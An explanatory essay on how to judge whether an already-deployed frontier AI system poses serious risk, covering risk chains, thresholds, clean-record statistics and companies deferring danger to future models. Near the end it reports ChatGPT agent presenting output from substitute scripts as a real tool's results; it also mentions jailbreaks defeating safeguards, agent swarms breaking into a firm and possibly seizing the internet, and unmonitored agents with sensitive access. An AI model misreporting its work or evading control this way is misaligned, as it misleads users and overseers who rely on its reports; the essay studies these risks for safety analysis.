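# Criteria for deciding whether an existing AI system already poses a risk

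## What it means for an existing AI system to pose a risk

An AI system poses a risk when there is a real chance that it will cause serious harm or help somebody else to cause it. Companies that build AI models have to judge that chance, and so do outside evaluators and governments. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time, and severe harm: mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems acting against human control. (Laws set the bar for "catastrophic" at various numbers of deaths or dollars.)

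A safety team or regulator often has to judge whether a model is dangerous when it is already in use. Millions of people may be sending it requests without anything terrible having happened. Neither that record nor the model's ability to do alarming things is enough to settle whether it is dangerous now.

### Harm, risk and capability

Harm is damage that has already occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Capability is what a model could do if somebody asked it to, or if it tried. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a dangerous capability as a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. For example, the same knowledge of biology can be used for medical research or to make a weapon.

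A system can pose a large risk even if it has caused no harm so far. In aviation, for example, US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. An aircraft type with one such failure per million hours would exceed that limit by a factor of a thousand. A single plane flying 3,000 hours a year would still have only about a 0.3% chance of the failure in any given year, so the regulator would ground the whole type even though nearly every plane had no such failure on record.

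Risk also belongs to a system, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and users. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, states that risk can change when deployment conditions change and is not a fixed number for the model alone.

### From model to harm

A model does severe damage only if several conditions are met. The model must have the ability. Either someone must want to misuse it, or the model itself must have a propensity for harm, meaning a tendency to do the harmful thing when it has the choice. An attacker also needs access to the model. The safeguards (refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring) must fail. Finally, the attempt must succeed in the real world, and most ambitious attempts of any kind fail.

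Murray and colleagues quantify the risk from such a chain by multiplying how often someone sets it off, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. In a hypothetical case, a model might be able to help criminal groups shut down a regional power grid, with each shutdown causing $1 billion in harm. Testers could not determine whether the model has this ability, so they put the probability at one half. The operator tolerates at most one such attack in twenty years, or 0.05 a year.

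| | At release | After a jailbreak spreads | After a theft of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Probability that the model has the ability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the attacker gets access | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability that safeguards fail | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Probability that the attack then succeeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Expected attacks per year** | **0.02** | **0.4** | **2** |

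At release the system passes, with one expected attack in fifty years. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, and the expected rate rises to one attack every two and a half years. Although the model has not changed, a certificate for the model rather than the system is no longer evidence that the system passes.

Unlike the other rows, the ability row can keep the expected rate under the limit in all three columns. If better tests cut its probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the rate is only 0.04 (40 × 0.01 × 0.1) even in the column where thieves have the weights. This is why evaluators are so keen to rule an ability out, which means showing by evidence that the system lacks it. A verdict based on a missing ability holds even if every safeguard fails. Failing to rule the ability out leaves the probability at 0.5 and doesn't show whether the system has the ability.

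Each probability being multiplied has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that simpler models often treat the steps as independent, although the late stages of a cyberattack depend strictly on the early ones. In the invented case, groups good enough to beat the safeguards are probably also better than average at attacking power grids. If they succeed half the time instead of one time in ten, the rate at release is 0.1 a year, and the system was over the limit from the start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) partly addresses this by basing its estimates for the separate steps on the same benchmark scores, so that a more capable model raises several of them together.

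When an AI system itself acts against human control, the number of attempts depends on how often it misbehaves per task and how many tasks it performs, rather than on the number of criminal groups. Even a model that misbehaves seriously in only one task per million makes ten attempts a year if it performs ten million tasks in that time.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The risks discussed so far are absolute. Many developers prefer to talk about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If criminals can already download a rival's unprotected model that helps them just as much, the marginal risk of the grid-attack model is close to zero, regardless of its absolute risk in the table.

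This makes sense, because withdrawing a model that adds no risk protects nobody, but it is hard to choose what to compare the model against. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe that the proper baseline is often unclear. It might be the world without current AI systems or the world with them, either including or excluding the company's own earlier models. They also want any increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

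Companies use different baselines to judge whether a model adds risk. When the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its members' safety frameworks, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before counting safeguards. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce. A model that only matches its competitors could therefore be considered dangerous by the first standard but not the second, even if everyone agrees on what it can do.

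A moving baseline also lets risk accumulate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. If ten releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, and each passes because 10% is small, the total ends up about 2.6 times where it began. Marginal comparison can keep the baseline from rising if, as in European transport regulation, a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

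For a system already in use, marginal risk is mostly useful for deciding whether removing the system would help, and it is a poor guide to how much danger people currently face.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Deciding whether an AI system already poses a risk requires a limit to compare the evidence with. A risk threshold sets that limit on the harm itself. For example, Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A capability threshold is a preset level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. It might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon.

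AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. According to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the main reason is that capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. In the invented table, for example, a company could test its own model for the ability, but it would have no good way of knowing that forty groups a year want to attack a power grid. Past data will not help much when the event has never happened. A company estimating the danger of its own product also has an obvious reason to want a low number.

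Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems right, but companies tend to omit the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because it gave no probability for any of the risks it listed.

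A capability threshold misses the differences between the table's three columns. Ability is the same in all three, so a rule that considers only ability gives the same verdict at release, after the jailbreak and after the theft. Test scores also give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo and colleagues point out, since a more skilled user may get more out of it than the testers did.

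Most frameworks have a second step for models that cross a capability threshold. The developer assesses whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is acceptable. At the time of the Forum's survey, OpenAI's test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk". The result depends on how much risk reduction counts as sufficient, which a capability test cannot determine.

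### What a clean record shows

Suppose there has been no AI catastrophe in 24 months, and that the chance of one is the same every month, *p*. The probability of getting through all 24 months without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 11.7%. By the usual 95% standard, 24 months without a catastrophe are therefore not enough to rule out any monthly risk below about 11.7%. Over a year, a monthly risk of 11.7% compounds to a 78% chance of catastrophe.

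Statisticians use the rule of three for this. After *n* trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, here 3/24 or 12.5%. Drug developers apply the rule to side effects that no trial patient has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use as a regulatory requirement.

The 12% is an upper bound, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Starting from that knowledge, the paper puts the chance of a reaction in the next patient at 0.022%.

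No similar older technology provides a starting estimate for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Two textbook priors for representing ignorance are the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior. After 24 months without a catastrophe, the uniform prior gives about a 4% chance of one in the next month, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 2%. This twofold difference comes entirely from the choice of prior.

A clean record can still show that a risk estimate is far too high, but it is nearly useless for telling a tolerable risk from one twenty times larger. If thieves held the invented system's weights and two attacks were expected a year, there would be only about a 2% chance of two years without an attack, so two quiet years would be strong evidence against that estimate. The chance is 45% at the 0.4 attacks a year expected after the jailbreak, and 96% at the original 0.02. Two quiet years therefore favour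 the acceptable system over the unacceptable one by only about two to one.

The bound on future catastrophes is no lower if we count conversations instead of months. People have had billions of conversations with these models, so the bound for each conversation is tiny, but the next two years will contain at least as many conversations. Multiplying the bound per conversation by an equal number of conversations again allows up to three catastrophes. If use is growing, the bound for the next two years is higher.

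The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part. Developers replaced their models several times during those 24 months and changed the tools, safeguards and user base as well. The 12% is therefore a sort of average over systems, many of them now retired, and not a bound for any single model. For a model that has been in service for three months, its own record gives an upper bound of 63% a month. The clean records of its weaker predecessors are evidence about it only to the extent that it resembles them, and developers advertise new models as different from earlier ones.

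### False alarms and missed dangers

Anyone judging an AI system on thin evidence can raise a false alarm about an acceptable system or miss the danger in a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Better evidence reduces both errors, but when the evidence is fixed, reducing one increases the other.

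When testing is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the errors are missed dangers or false alarms. Suppose that testing could not settle whether a hundred systems are dangerous, and that ten of them are. If critics must prove danger, all hundred stay in use, which means ten missed dangers. If developers must prove safety, all hundred are restricted, which means ninety false alarms. Requiring proof of safety is therefore better if a missed danger does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for mass-casualty weapons, at least when the restriction is an extra filter. It is much less clear that it is met when the restriction is withdrawing a system that hospitals depend on.

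A safety margin implicitly shifts the burden of proof toward showing that a system is safe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities and for safeguards that attackers bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds often have no such margin, so models are in effect presumed safe when the evidence is uncertain.

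A cautious estimate can make a risk look smaller, depending on which number is estimated cautiously. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "conservative" upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The upper bound therefore made a real alarm easier to dismiss. An evaluator who assumes the worst about a monitoring tool's false-alarm rate can likewise dismiss its first alert too easily.

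The burden of proof can also vary by remedy. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Because of this doubt, the companies added safeguards, but they still released the models.

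## Why danger is placed in the next model

Companies that release a model without being able to rule out that it is dangerous often say that the real danger lies with a later one. Independent researchers have also placed the danger in later models for years. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models would be too dangerous to put online for anyone to download. In a footnote they wrote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere they called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be capable enough to pose extreme risks.

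In April 2026 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much risk its existing models pose. Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks "for a model at this capability level", but said the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

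On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, warning that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet within six to 12 months (Stan Choe, Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). He hoped to gain a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up*), so he evidently thought they had not reached those levels yet. The same month the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

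People outside the companies also talk this way. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI firm, the security researcher Krystal Jackson said that "in the next instance" a swarm might attack hospitals, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). There are exceptions. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that frontier models already posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", and placed only the biological and autonomy risks in the future.

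All of these people may be right. A statement that the danger lies in a future model becomes a deferral when it leaves open whether the present model is dangerous.

### Sound reasons for looking ahead

The simplest reason is that models keep getting more capable. If a 10% risk of extinction were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, which few people would call low. Hubinger's two judgements are consistent if most of the risk comes from stronger models later in the decade.

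Growth in ability also weakens the evidence from older models. In its April report, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had shown no sign of coherent dangerous goals, so Mythos Preview, which came from a similar process, probably had none either. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier releases had been. A developer who accepts that reasoning has to expect that its conclusions about today's model will not carry over to a much stronger one.

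Safeguards also need lead time. Luca Righetti, in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that recent filters against weapons requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. He distinguishes the date when a company should start building a safeguard from the date when the safeguard must work reliably. Suppose a filter takes six months to build and a new model comes out every six weeks. The company then has to start work about four releases before the dangerous one, when it can truthfully say that its current model doesn't need the filter.

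Righetti wants less effort to go into proving that today's AI systems are safe and more into working out how to tell whether future ones are dangerous, partly because a rigorous trial can take so long. Four new frontier models came out during his own. He would accept a company running at an elevated risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards. This exception does not cover a developer who has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall them.

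Early alarms can also be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. At first it released a version less than a tenth of that size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

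GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and people still bring it up when a developer calls a new model too dangerous to release. The false alarm delayed one model by nine months, but it probably did more harm by making later warnings less credible. A safety team that remembers GPT-2 has some reason to wait for better evidence before it calls the present model dangerous.

### Pressure to release and the last release as the baseline

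Some reasons for placing the danger in the next model are worse, and the most obvious is money. A company that delays releasing a finished model gives up revenue and may disappoint customers, neither of which is an immediate concern with a model that does not exist yet. When the evidence is ambiguous, worrying about the next model therefore costs the company much less than worrying about the finished one.

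Competition is another reason danger is placed in the next model. Choe reports that Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that safety researchers feel "their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence". On this view, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place. Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy had included a commitment to pause. Anthropic argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

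This may well be true, but it is an argument about marginal risk, so it is not evidence that any model is safe. A company that relies on it should be able to say that its model is dangerous and that it is releasing the model anyway. Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its own contribution to them is small.

Each uneventful release also becomes the standard for judging the next. The classic account of this problem is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan asks why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a flaw that its engineers knew about. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned away part of one. The engineers calculated that the seal would survive even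 more damage and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted. On the 25th flight, a joint failed and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed their procedures and believed their own analyses, so individual wrongdoing does not explain the disaster. The 24 earlier flights without a disaster were also weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they excluded only a risk above about 12% per flight.

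The errors in Anthropic's April report could set a precedent, as the first burned O-ring did at NASA. Anthropic judged them tolerable for one model but said they would not be tolerable for a stronger one, which was a better response than NASA's. The danger is that a later team will accept similar errors because nothing happened last time.

AI developers also openly use their own earlier models as a baseline. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found this reasonable, but he disliked that Anthropic used it to skip some manual tests. He also worries that a company could hold back its strongest model as too dangerous, then excuse a second model from extra precautions because the first is stronger, though he doesn't think that happened here. The comparison was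 also less clear-cut than it sounds, since *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos on two evaluations related to chemical and biological weapons.

### Arguments about red lines that models may have crossed

If everyone agreed in advance on what a dangerous model looks like, it would be harder to keep claiming that the danger lies in the next model. David Manheim (2026) argues in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* that people have tried this and failed. They drew red lines, but each time models reached one, people argued about definitions.

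One of his examples is chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company says it focuses primarily on biological ones. Another example is independent action on the internet. Early proposals treated this as something to forbid, but companies now sell it as a product, and one coding tool has an option to turn off all requests for approval. His third example is self-replication. He writes that the debate about it turned into "does this count?", and Anthropic then reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of autonomy. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

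The second example is his best, because anybody can check that agents now act online. The third doesn't support his point, because a saturated test cannot rule the ability out but doesn't show that the model has it either. His claim about chemical weapons set off the kind of dispute he describes. One commenter objected that no AI model can replace expensive equipment and laboratory skills. Another replied that the equipment costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. The first answered that a mass-casualty attack would take industrial quantities, and that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had spent $30 million on its factory. Neither had a measurement of how much an AI model changes the outcome.

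Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post Manheim had used as an example, replied in the comments that he had meant only to ask how people could decide when to stop if they needed to, not to define specific lines. He argued that the failures so far show that people must work harder to agree on lines, and he compared giving up on them to concluding from a murder that criminal law is unnecessary.

Von Wendt also defines a red line differently from Manheim, as a rule about what developers may do, such as how much computing power they may use for training or which safety tests they must run first. Manheim's examples are mostly things that a model can do or that happen in the world. This difference seems to me the most useful point in the exchange, because an inspector can check computing power on the day of training, while "significant help to a novice" may take a year to measure.

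Manheim answered that red lines are great if they are enforced. Each ignored line weakens the next, and he fears that even dozens of deaths from an AI-enabled chemical attack would be treated as one more crossed line. Von Wendt agreed that people need enforcement most, but he would keep drawing lines in the meantime, since ignoring or redrawing one is itself a signal. Manheim's argument is stronger on this last point if the lines come from companies that can redraw them alone, but legal lines are different, at least where a regulator can stop a release.

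*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the background to this exchange. It starts from an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. People look at each other to find out whether there is an emergency, and if everyone is trying to look calm, they all conclude that there is none.

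Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought AI would never provide such a signal, because every sign would be ambiguous and experts would keep saying that artificial general intelligence was far away. He once asked a panel of such experts to name the least impressive achievement they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

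The events of September 2026 are partial evidence against him. Within days of a safety researcher's public resignation and new disclosures about attacks by AI agents, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all warned of grave danger, ABC News reported. Such warnings had become respectable, but the three called for slower development of future models, which left open how to judge the ones already in use.

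### Rewriting thresholds as models approach them

Capability thresholds are red lines that companies set for themselves. In principle they solve the problem of definitions, because the developer writes down in advance what would count as dangerous. But the developer can also rewrite them. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds between February and July 2026, shortly before its August risk report. The table compares the February version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

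| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: ability | The model significantly helps threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | The model can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could complete the whole project with it |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: harm | Potentially "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Potentially "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
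| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further |

Anthropic said it made the first change "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, it called the new wording a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. Anthropic added that its earlier arguments for why a model did not meet the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

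Mowshowitz calls the change a weakening. He argues that making such a weapon involves many obstacles, and that a model might help with several of them without replacing a top specialist. A well-funded state might also manage with second-rate virologists. He describes the new threshold as strictly harder to cross, but this overlooks the second row of the table. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the July threshold but not the February one.

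He is right, though, that the threshold for ability rose. Anthropic's point about its earlier arguments does not address his objection. A model that gives no significant help certainly can't replace a leading expert, so the earlier conclusions mostly still hold. The change matters for a future model that gives a great deal of help but still falls short of the expert. The February wording would have covered such a model, provided the weapon was terrible enough, but the July wording does not.

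The research threshold changed in two steps. In April Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company had meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

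The choice of baseline can determine whether AI counts as having doubled the rate of progress. In a footnote, Anthropic imagines normal progress as a ninefold gain each year, counting both computing power and better algorithms. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose that human researchers run short of ideas, so that progress without AI would fall to threefold a year, and that AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. They have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, because two years at threefold also give ninefold. But observed progress has not accelerated, so the models have not crossed the July threshold unless they could also replace the whole research staff.

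That choice is defensible if the aim is to detect a runaway process, but it means AI systems could be responsible for half of a company's progress, in this sense, without triggering the threshold. Anthropic has another threshold for models that are in a position to sabotage important work, which should cover part of that situation.

There is an earlier precedent in Anthropic's policy, which in 2023 treated a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had come to believe that abilities at that level did not require the safeguards. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was unsettled that the company had also substantially changed another threshold without explaining why.

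None of this proves bad faith. People learn more about a danger as they get closer to it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concedes that if companies could never loosen a rule, they would never write a strict one. But the timing is awkward, because in February, before either change, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold then in force. Mowshowitz now expects any frontier lab whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He wants changes made in response to a pending release to meet a much higher standard.

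An easy remedy would be to judge each new model by both the old and new wording. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say so explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old weapons threshold but not the new one, although he believed it did not.

### How a warning never comes due

The pieces fit together in a cycle.

1. A developer releases model A and says that A is acceptable but that its successor, B, may not be.
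2. The developer finishes B. The old warning now applies to a product that is ready for sale.
3. Testers cannot rule out that B is dangerous. But B is only somewhat more capable than A, and A has caused no disaster, so the developer decides that B is acceptable too.
4. The developer releases B and says that model C may not be acceptable.

The mistake is in the third step. The warning about B expressed doubt, and only a finding about B can remove that doubt. If testing has found nothing new, the probability of danger the developer gave to "the next model" still applies when that model goes on sale.

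Suppose that at each release the developer honestly thinks the next model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. After ten such releases, the chance that at least one of the ten was dangerous is 65%. Yet the developer has called each one acceptable, and none of its warnings sounded extreme. If the tenth model is the first dangerous one, the first nine reassurances were true, and the tenth is false but sounds the same.

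Critics of the AI companies have also suspected that talk of future catastrophe distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various dangers.

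Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned participants much more than extinction did. Given the sample size, this is good evidence that such headlines do not greatly distract the public from immediate harms, at least right after people read them.

The experiments provide little evidence about deferral inside a company, because the participants had no model to release and no deadline. Few of the immediate harms in the experiments were the severe ones at issue here, so someone could be very worried about biased hiring software and still assume that only a future model could help make a weapon.

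### Telling a forecast from a deferral

A warning about the next model is a forecast only if it specifies an observation that would change the verdict on risk and somebody checks for that observation when the model arrives. Otherwise the warning just postpones the verdict, even if it is sincere.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 does fairly well on this test, even though the alarm was false. The company said in advance what kinds of misuse it feared and promised to discuss its decision again in six months. It looked for misuse before releasing the full model, and changed its mind when it found little.

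Seger and colleagues made no prediction in their footnote, so it contains nothing to test. Hubinger's estimate is a prediction, but nobody can check it when the next model arrives. Humanity's survival to 2027 would be almost as likely if the risk of extinction within a decade were 10% as if it were 0.1%. To be useful for judging a particular model, the estimate would need to include some sign that could be observed before an extinction.

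Anthropic's April report is a mixed case, because the company has not always deferred the question of danger to the next model. The report has a section on observations that could change the company's assessment. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also retroactively raised the verdict it had published in February.

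Anthropic's warning about its own errors has held up less well. By August the company was using a more capable model internally, which raised the question of whether its standard of rigour had improved enough. Mowshowitz lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Some of the lapses may date from before April. But when Anthropic warned that its rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models", it did not specify how many errors, or what kind, would be too many for the new model.

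Amodei's warning has a date, unlike most such warnings. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports his estimate that agents might gain the ability to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Counted from September 2026, that period runs from March to September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, one may still have been capable of it. For the warning to be checkable, Amodei or an outside evaluator would have to say before March 2027 which test result would show that a swarm had the ability.

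## Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent: acting on a risk that could not be ruled out

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stricter safeguards without having established that it was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 early that year, it judged that its ordinary protections were enough, but it expected later models to come close to its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, or cross it. In May it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user.

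### Why Anthropic tightened its safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reached the threshold for ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate degree, in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

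When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that ASL-3 also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 was placed under ASL-3 because of this clause. An ordinary capability threshold requires a developer to act once somebody shows that the model has the ability, whereas Anthropic's rule required it to act unless it could show that the model did not.

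The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Anthropic released the model alongside a weaker one, Claude Sonnet 4, and published results for both in an accompanying report, the system card.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the ability out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
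| Questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing virus DNA that works and also evades suppliers' screening | Success with at least one pathogen | None | None |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the two lines on the other. Its answers to questions on biological weapons suggested lower risk, but Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Even the older Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on the image questions, so that test was saturated. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. In a trial where people drafted weapons plans, those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those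 with only the internet. Anthropic had set 2.8 as acceptable, but the groups of eight to ten people were too small to reliably distinguish the two numbers.

These results make it hard to claim with confidence that Opus 4 couldn't help a novice make a weapon, though they don't establish that it could. Anthropic was therefore right to apply the stricter standard. It described this as a precaution that its policy allowed, but the policy, as Anthropic itself explained the rule, required it.

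Anthropic applied the rule less strictly to Sonnet 4, which it kept under ASL-2. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between the line for ruling the ability out and the line for ruling it in, a range where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in line, but the policy depended on ruling the ability out. Other evidence did support the decision: people with Sonnet 4 scored only 1.70 times as high as the control group in the planning trial, and Deloitte found the model about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Still, a stricter reader of the same results could have put both models under ASL-3.

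### Why OpenAI called ChatGPT agent "High"

In OpenAI's framework, a High rating in biology means that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would treat it as High anyway. It had never treated a model as High before, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

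SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about laboratory problems in virology, the agent did no better than earlier models. When SecureBio asked it to use a specialised design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the tool's results.

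Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version that had no refusal training. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It also gave them wrong details that could have led a semi-experienced person to waste months of work.

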